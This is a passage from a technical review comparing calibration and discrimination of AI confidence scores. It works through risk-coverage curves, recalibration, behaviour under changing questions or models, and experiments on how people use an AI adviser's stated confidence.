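The upper end of the surveyed range may be too low for some questions. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC2 of about 0.90 on trivia questions for open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. It measured confidence as the total probability a model assigned to different wordings of the same answer. Yona and colleagues, however, focus mainly on obscure facts, where discrimination is probably worse.

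Their own solution is for models to give doubtful answers but word them cautiously. They want the wording to match how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked again. This wouldn't help a review rule catch errors that a model repeats every time, because the model would state them firmly and still meet the standard.

### Risk–coverage curves

Yona and colleagues also advise against judging a model by ECE or AUROC2 alone. They recommend plotting how many correct answers it must give up to reach each error rate. The standard plot of this kind is the risk–coverage curve. We sort the answers from most to least confident, accept them in that order, and plot the share of accepted answers that are wrong (risk) against the share of all answers accepted (coverage). Cacioli's accuracy at 50% coverage is one point on such a curve.

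The small model in *Calibrated Evidence Inference* got 7.3% of all its answers wrong, but only 2.6% of the 80% it was most confident in and none of the top 35%. That top group has 427 answers, so its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare each curve with the best possible curve at the same accuracy. A model that gets 70% right and orders its answers perfectly makes no errors until coverage reaches 70%. The gap between the ideal and actual curves shows how much a better ordering could help at each level of coverage.

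AUROC2 reduces the whole ordering to one number, so models with the same AUROC2 can have very different curves. For example, suppose two more models each get 70 of 100 answers right, like Model C.

- **Model G** gives 100% confidence to 40 answers, all of them right, and 50% to the other 60, of which 30 are right.
- **Model H** gives 90% to 10 answers, of which five are right; 80% to 56 answers, all of them right; and 30% to the last 34, of which nine are right.

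All three models have an AUROC2 of 0.786. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

| Coverage | Model C | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| 60% | 10% | 17% | 8% |
| 80% | 23% | 25% | 19% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Model G is best for someone who accepts only the most confident 10% of answers, and Model H is worst. At 60% coverage the order is reversed. The best model therefore depends on the stakes. If each review adds 1 to the total loss and each missed error adds 5, the loss at each model's best cutoff is 59 for Model H, 60 for Model G and 70 for Model C. If a missed error adds 20, Model G's loss is still 60, but the lowest loss for the other two is 100, which comes from reviewing everything.

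The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) gives the most weight to errors among the answers accepted first. An accepted error still counts as coverage grows, and it raises the error rate most when few answers have been accepted. With 100 answers, an error in first place counts about 519 times as much as one in last place. A lower AURC is better. Model G has an AURC of 0.117, Model C 0.147 and Model H 0.213.

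*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) considers this weighting excessive. It proposes dividing the accepted errors by the number of all answers instead of the number accepted, as Yona and colleagues do in their simulation. But the area under this curve depends only on accuracy and AUROC2, so it is 0.09 for all three models and doesn't show Model H's confident errors. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses a version of AURC because it emphasises such errors, which a rejection rule would let through. The full curve is safer than either summary unless the coverage is already fixed.

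### The case for calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, want every benchmark to report a calibration score next to accuracy. They checked the technical reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. They argue that AUROC2 is harder to interpret than calibration and less useful in deployment, because it doesn't measure whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

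Model B supports the view that calibration matters more when a rule uses a model's stated confidence without adjusting it. Its AUROC2 is perfect, yet its total loss is 150, higher than that of either other model. This could easily happen in automated systems where one program acts on another's confidence and nobody has the labelled answers needed to recalibrate it.

However, part of their argument is about discrimination. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time and say that the better-calibrated one is more useful because its errors are "flagged". But Model A is perfectly calibrated and flags nothing, and they describe the same kind of model when they define calibration. With a fixed number of reviews, ranking determines the whole result, so their claim that ranking is less useful is wrong.

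Yu and colleagues give better evidence that good ranking isn't enough. They studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. The penalty was 1 for a review, 3 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed warm day. So when the classifier predicted a safe day, review was worthwhile if the chance of error was above 1%.

They trained a second model to estimate the chance of error from six kinds of signals. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (an AUROC2 of 0.889 compared with 0.869), and its overall Brier score was also slightly better. But it led to more reviews (44% of days instead of 31%) and a higher cost per day (0.567 instead of 0.416), which neither standard measure would have predicted. The second model was trained on only 1,195 days, about 8% of them errors, which is very little data for telling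 a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk. The result may be specific to this classifier, since the second model's estimates beat raw confidence for six of the 12 other classifiers they tried.

### What recalibration can repair

Developers can repair poor calibration with labelled answers, but this usually can't improve discrimination. Most recalibration methods apply an increasing function to the confidence numbers, which keeps their order and therefore AUROC2 the same. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) points out that this is true of any strictly increasing function. The risk–coverage curve doesn't change either, because the same answers are accepted at each level of coverage.

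Gupta found that recalibrating language models' confidence cut their ECE by 86–98% but changed AUROC2 by no more than 0.007. Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern in image classifiers, where a standard correction improved ECE but hardly changed the risk–coverage curve. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved the curve the most.

There are exceptions. Temperature scaling, the correction that Rabanser and Papernot tested, divides a model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With three or more options, this can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 49% and 1% on one question and 48%, 26% and 26% on another. Dividing the raw scores by 0.5 changes the top probabilities to 51% and 63%, so the answer to the second question now has the higher confidence.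 In practice, such changes usually have little effect on discrimination. Recalibrating in wide bins can also make discrimination worse, as it would for Model B.

Recalibration can greatly improve discrimination if it uses information besides the confidence number. Model F, from the example on pooling subjects, perfectly separated its errors from its correct answers within geography and within law, but its overall AUROC2 was only 0.38. Recalibrating each subject separately would raise that to 1, because the correction would use each question's subject.

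If a developer has enough labelled answers to the kind of questions the system will face, discrimination is a better reason than calibration to choose one model over another. Without those answers, a rule with a fixed cutoff depends on how well calibrated the model already is.

### When the questions or the model change

A correction fitted to one set of questions can fail on another. Suppose Model C moves to harder questions and gets only 30% right, but still gives 90% confidence to the same share of its right answers and the same share of its wrong answers as before. Only 62% of its answers with 90% confidence are now right. The old rule still accepts them, and the total cost is 133 per 100 answers, which is more than the cost of reviewing everything.

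In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested 13 language models that graded other models' answers on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarising. They recalibrated each grader on one task and applied the correction to another, which did harm in 34% of cases. Fitting the correction to 16 labelled answers from the new task reduced that to 9%, although this correction was also simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two. They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it, because two tasks can have identical questions and confidence scores but different right answers.

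*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperature scaling to chest X-rays from one dataset and applied it to another. Confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four settings. This was inevitable because the classifiers had been underconfident on the first dataset, so the correction made every prediction more confident. The mixed effect on expected calibration error (ECE) is better evidence that the correction didn't transfer.

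A model can also change while the questions stay the same. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues studied this with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training. They trained small add-ons on early checkpoints to estimate confidence, then tested them on later ones. They checked whether confidence kept up with the model's knowledge by looking at questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong.

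On quiz questions from *Jeopardy!*, the add-on for Marin 8B had an AUROC2 of 0.834 over all questions but only 0.759 on those whose outcome had changed. Guessing that the later checkpoint was right gave 0.735. An add-on trained on the later checkpoints scored 0.825, so the information needed to do better was available. Confidence based on the probability of equivalent answers, which required no training, scored 0.886 over all questions but 0.760 on the changed ones.

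On trivia questions, Wang and colleagues also reused an early checkpoint's confidence scores, unchanged, for later checkpoints. The reused scores had an AUROC2 of at least 0.829 over all questions, because most easy questions stay easy. On the changed questions, their AUROC2 was exactly 0.5. A developer who kept an old confidence estimator after updating a model could see a good overall score and miss that the estimator no longer reflected what the model had learned or forgotten.

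These experiments tested trained estimators and answer probabilities, not simple recalibration functions, but they show that discrimination can also get worse when a model changes. It can also get worse when the questions change. When Wang and colleagues moved to biomedical questions, most of the advantage of training on the later checkpoints disappeared, and Rabanser and Papernot found that risk–coverage curves got worse as images became more distorted. After a change in the model or the questions, both properties have to be measured again with new labelled data.

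### Sorting court cases for review

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* tested a more elaborate review system on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 estimated how strongly each paragraph of a case suggested a violation, and the system combined these estimates mathematically. Each model also gave one overall probability for the case. On a balanced sample of 200 cases, the combined estimates had a lower AUROC for predicting violations than the overall probabilities did, by 0.014 for Claude and 0.068 for GPT-5.5. Claude's ECE was 0.46 with the combined estimates and 0.16 with the overall probabilities.

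One of the combining methods assumed that 89.8% of cases end in a violation, the rate in the training data, so it treated any paragraph that scored below 89.8% as evidence against a violation. In one case where the court had found a violation, Claude's nine paragraph scores averaged 79%, but this method combined them into a 12% chance of a violation.

The study's main claim is that combining the scores still makes it easier to decide which cases need a person. With one faulty method removed, the combined system sent about 87% of would-be errors to a reviewer, compared with 68% for the models' own probabilities. But it caught more errors by sending more cases to review, and it decided only about 21% of cases automatically, compared with 51–59%. Its automatic decisions were also less accurate. Dividing the missed errors by the automatic decisions gives an error rate of 20–22% for the combined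 system and 12–14% for the models alone.

On the full set of 1,000 cases, a tuned version with recalibrated scores and separate cutoffs for the two outcomes decided 14% of cases automatically with 96.8% accuracy, compared with 29% and 85.9% for an untuned version. These results seem to come from a simple word-frequency model, since the language models scored only 200 cases.

Violations made up 89.8% of the full set, so a program that always predicted a violation would be more accurate than the untuned version without any review. If a review costs 1 and a missed error costs 5, that program would cost 0.51 per case and the tuned system about 0.89. The tuned system is cheaper than both always predicting a violation and reviewing every case only if a missed error costs roughly 9 to 30 times as much as a review.

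## Which property matters more when a person reads the confidence?

A person who reads a model's confidence can weigh it against their own opinion, trust it less after a few confident errors, or ignore it, instead of applying a fixed cutoff. The effects of calibration and discrimination therefore depend partly on what readers know about the model and whether they find out when it is wrong.

### Combining a model's answer with one's own

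Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, work out how a person can best use a model's advice. The person should take the model's answer if, given the model's confidence, it is more likely to be right than their own, and otherwise keep their own.

Suppose someone is right 55% of the time, including on questions the model gets wrong. With Model C, they should follow the 60 answers marked 90% and use their own judgement on the 40 marked 40%. They would get 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 55% = 76% right, which is more than the person or the model could get alone. The table gives the result for all three models.

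| Model | Person takes the confidence at face value | Person knows the accuracy at each confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 86.5% |
| C | 76% | 76% |

Discrimination limits how much the person can gain from reading the confidence, and calibration determines how much of that they actually gain if they take the numbers literally. Model A can't help them beyond its own accuracy. Model B could help them most, but only if they know that its answers with 98% confidence are wrong. The person gains less if they find the same questions hard as the model does.

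Li and Steyvers also derive a formula for models with many confidence levels. It assumes that the log odds of confidence, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, follow two normal distributions of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. If the model's accuracy is $\theta$ and the person's is $c_h$, their best combined accuracy is

$$\theta\,[1-\Phi(r)]+c_h\,[\theta\,\Phi(r)+(1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)]$$

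$$r=\frac{1}{d}\left[\ln\frac{c_h}{1-c_h}-\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right]-\frac d2$$

The first part of the formula covers questions where the person rightly follows the model, and the second covers those where they keep their own answer. AUROC2 is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$. Calibration doesn't appear because the formula assumes the person already knows how accurate the model is at each confidence level. Discrimination stops mattering if the person is close to guessing, since they should always follow the model in that case.

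### Five simulated advisers

Li and Steyvers tested these predictions on 110 people, who watched coloured dots move across a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer. Each person worked with one of five AIs for 100 trials and saw the correct answer after every trial. The last column below applies the formula to a person who is right 55% of the time, the average accuracy without the AI's help.

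| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC2 | People alone | People with the AI | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

Better discrimination led people to better final answers. An AI with 55% accuracy and an AUROC2 of 0.99 helped them significantly more than AIs with 66% accuracy and AUROC2 values of 0.89 or lower. A less accurate model can therefore help people more if they can tell when to ignore it.

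But an AUROC2 of 0.99 is far above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found for realistic factual questions. Across that range, the formula predicts an increase of only about five percentage points, from 69% to 74%. The experiment also doesn't fully separate discrimination from calibration, because an AI with an AUROC2 of 0.50 is miscalibrated if its confidence varies at all.

The formula also assumes that people know their own chance of being right, but they often don't. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, participants had an average meta-d' of only 0.09 with guidance from people and 0.13 with guidance from an AI, so their confidence barely distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people with better metacognitive skills came closer to the best possible use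 of advice.

### The argument from pairs of people

Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that discrimination is the key to trusting an AI appropriately and using its advice well. Their article reports no new experiment or data and relies mainly on a 2010 study by Bahrami and colleagues. In that study, two people each judged which of two displays contained a higher-contrast patch, then discussed their answer if they disagreed.

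Pairs with similar skill did better together than the better member did alone, but pairs with very unequal skill did worse. A model in which partners share their confidence fitted the results better than one in which they share only their choices. Pescetelli and colleagues later found that pairs benefited more when their members' confidence discriminated better. Lee and colleagues conclude that an AI's confidence is of little use unless it differs between right and wrong answers.

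They propose telling users how well an AI's confidence discriminates, in addition to its confidence in each answer. Since few people would understand a meta-d' of 3.2, they suggest a thermometer-like scale or a short demonstration with one good and one poor AI. It is still unclear whether this would help more than reporting the AI's accuracy. They also distinguish trust from good use of advice, since someone can trust an AI to the right degree and still combine its answers badly with their own.

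### Can people correct a miscalibrated adviser?

People can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence and underconfidence if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's confidence whether its answer was right. The task again involved coloured dots, but this time the colours were equally common, so participants had only the AI's confidence to guide them. After each of 50 trials, they learned whether the AI had been right, which it was half the time.

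| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident AIs as with the standard one. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the equation

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the AI's confidence and $v$ is the chance that the person thinks it is right. The intercept $b$ represents general trust, and the slope $w$ represents sensitivity to the AI's confidence. At the start, people thought an AI that reported 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. With the overconfident AI, $b$ fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while with the underconfident one it rose from 0.57 to 2.5.

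People found it much harder to correct for reversed confidence. In the group that saw it, 44% still scored 60% or less over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in the other groups. People's adjustments are therefore closer to the order-preserving form of recalibration than to Murphy's, which would repair a reversed scale completely.

These results probably overstate how easily people could learn to read a real model's confidence. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly, so an ideal observer could have scored 97%. With a typical language model, confident answers are sometimes wrong and doubtful ones are often right, so people would learn less from each trial. Users also often find out late, or never, whether an answer was right.

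People who haven't learned to correct for an AI's miscalibration can reject good advice. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found in two experiments that people more often rejected correct advice from an underconfident AI, so the AI improved their accuracy less. People's response to confidence also depends on what the AI is confident about. In the high-accuracy condition of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people's ratings differed from the AI's by an average of 26 points when the AI was very confident that someone was lying, and by 15 points when it was very confident that they were telling the truth.

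### What readers learn from wording alone

Chatbot users usually see text without a confidence number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's confidence its text conveys. In their experiments, 301 people read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence from the model's token probabilities, which participants never saw.

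| Model | Questions | AUROC2, model's confidence | AUROC2, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' estimates had a much higher ECE than the models' own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better. With GPT-3.5, their ECE was about 0.29, the same as everyone else's.

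Longer explanations made readers more confident without improving their judgement. The average AUROC2 was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". One possible cause is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence. In a second set of experiments, the explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence regardless of the model's token probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched those probabilities. This simulated a model whose wording reflects its confidence, but they didn't test such a model directly.

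Even in these matched cases, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most participants had little specialist knowledge and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They were better at recognising doubtful answers, but couldn't replace them with more accurate ones. Someone who could look up the answer or ask an expert might benefit more.

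The exact sizes of the gaps may not apply to current models or ordinary use. The models are old. The researchers also chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so low-confidence answers were more common than usual. Participants don't seem to have received feedback, which might have helped them learn to interpret the explanations.

### Learning calibration from a miscalibrated model

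An adviser's confidence can also affect how people judge things after the adviser is gone. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, tested this with 300 novices recruited online. Participants looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Half the cells were blasts. After studying 40 examples, participants went through three phases:

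1. **Training:** they judged 100 images and saw the true cell type after each answer.
2. **Practice with AI:** they judged another 100 and saw the AI's prediction after each answer, but not the truth.
3. **Test:** they judged 180 images with no feedback and no AI. The main analysis used 120 of these judgements. A better Brier score gave participants a better chance of a $4 bonus.

All participants saw predictions from the same neural network, which was about 94% accurate, but three groups of 100 saw them in different forms. The first group saw the network's original probabilities. The network had learned from the averaged judgements of skilled annotators, so its probabilities were too cautious for its accuracy, with a reliability term of 0.036. The second group saw recalibrated probabilities, with a reliability term of 0.005. More than 80% of these were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third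 group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

| AI display | Reliability in training | Change by test | Resolution in training | Change by test | Accuracy in training | Change by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.063 | −0.020 | 0.058 | +0.010 | 70.3% | +3.8 points |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | No clear change | 0.059 | No clear change | 69.2% | +3.0 points |
| Label only | 0.067 | No clear change | 0.047 | No clear change | 67.3% | +2.6 points |

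Only the group that saw the miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Its reliability term improved by 0.026 more than the recalibrated group's and 0.021 more than the label-only group's, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. With 100 answers in five bins, chance adds roughly 0.01 to each participant's reliability term, but it affects all three groups about equally.

The effect on resolution is less certain. Resolution rose in the original group, but the differences from the other groups were only 0.008 and 0.006, and both intervals include zero. Resolution here measures how well participants told the two kinds of cell apart rather than how well they recognised their own errors.

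The improvement came from less extreme answers. In training, almost half of answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. Hegeman and colleagues fitted an equation like the one in *Learning to Trust*, where a slope of 1 means that a person's probabilities are neither too extreme nor too cautious. In the original group, the slope rose from 0.29 in training to 0.55 in the test. If we ignore a small general bias, these slopes imply that about 65% of the cells given a 90% probability were blasts in training, and about 77% in the test.

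Participants could have done this by becoming more cautious about every cell or by learning which cells were hard. To find out which they did, Hegeman and colleagues recalibrated everyone's answers, which removes any general shift in caution, and checked whether the answers had become more informative. The answers were only slightly more informative, and the groups that saw probabilities improved no more than the label-only group. Participants seem to have copied the AI's general level of caution without learning which cells were hard.

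### Is a calibrated adviser always the right target?

The blast-cell experiment is evidence that calibration shouldn't be the only target when the aim is to teach people. It doesn't show that a miscalibrated model gives better advice, because participants took the test without AI. A novice with 70% accuracy who can consult a model with 94% accuracy should usually follow it, and overly cautious probabilities could discourage them from doing so.

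For advice, the most useful distortion may instead be overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used data from thousands of interactions to model how people respond to advice, then adjusted an AI's confidence to improve people's final answers. People performed better on four tasks with images, text and tables when the AI appeared more confident than it should have.

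This could work because people often underuse good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw predictions from an AI they knew had been right about 76% of the time. Explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The study was small, with about 27 participants (inferred from its test statistics).

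The blast-cell experiment also can't show that miscalibration itself helped. The original probabilities were both miscalibrated and moderate, and moderate probabilities suited novices who were right about 70% of the time. A less accurate but well-calibrated model would also give moderate probabilities and might teach just as well. Telling people to be less certain might work too. Hegeman and colleagues tested neither. They also studied only one task in a single session, so they don't know whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other judgements.

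Distorting probabilities toward caution helped overconfident novices, but could make an underconfident person do worse. Exaggerated confidence may stop working once users have seen enough errors to discount it, as people did with the overconfident AI in Li and Steyvers' experiment. Hegeman and colleagues recommend that developers keep the calibrated probability available and disclose any version adjusted for teaching.
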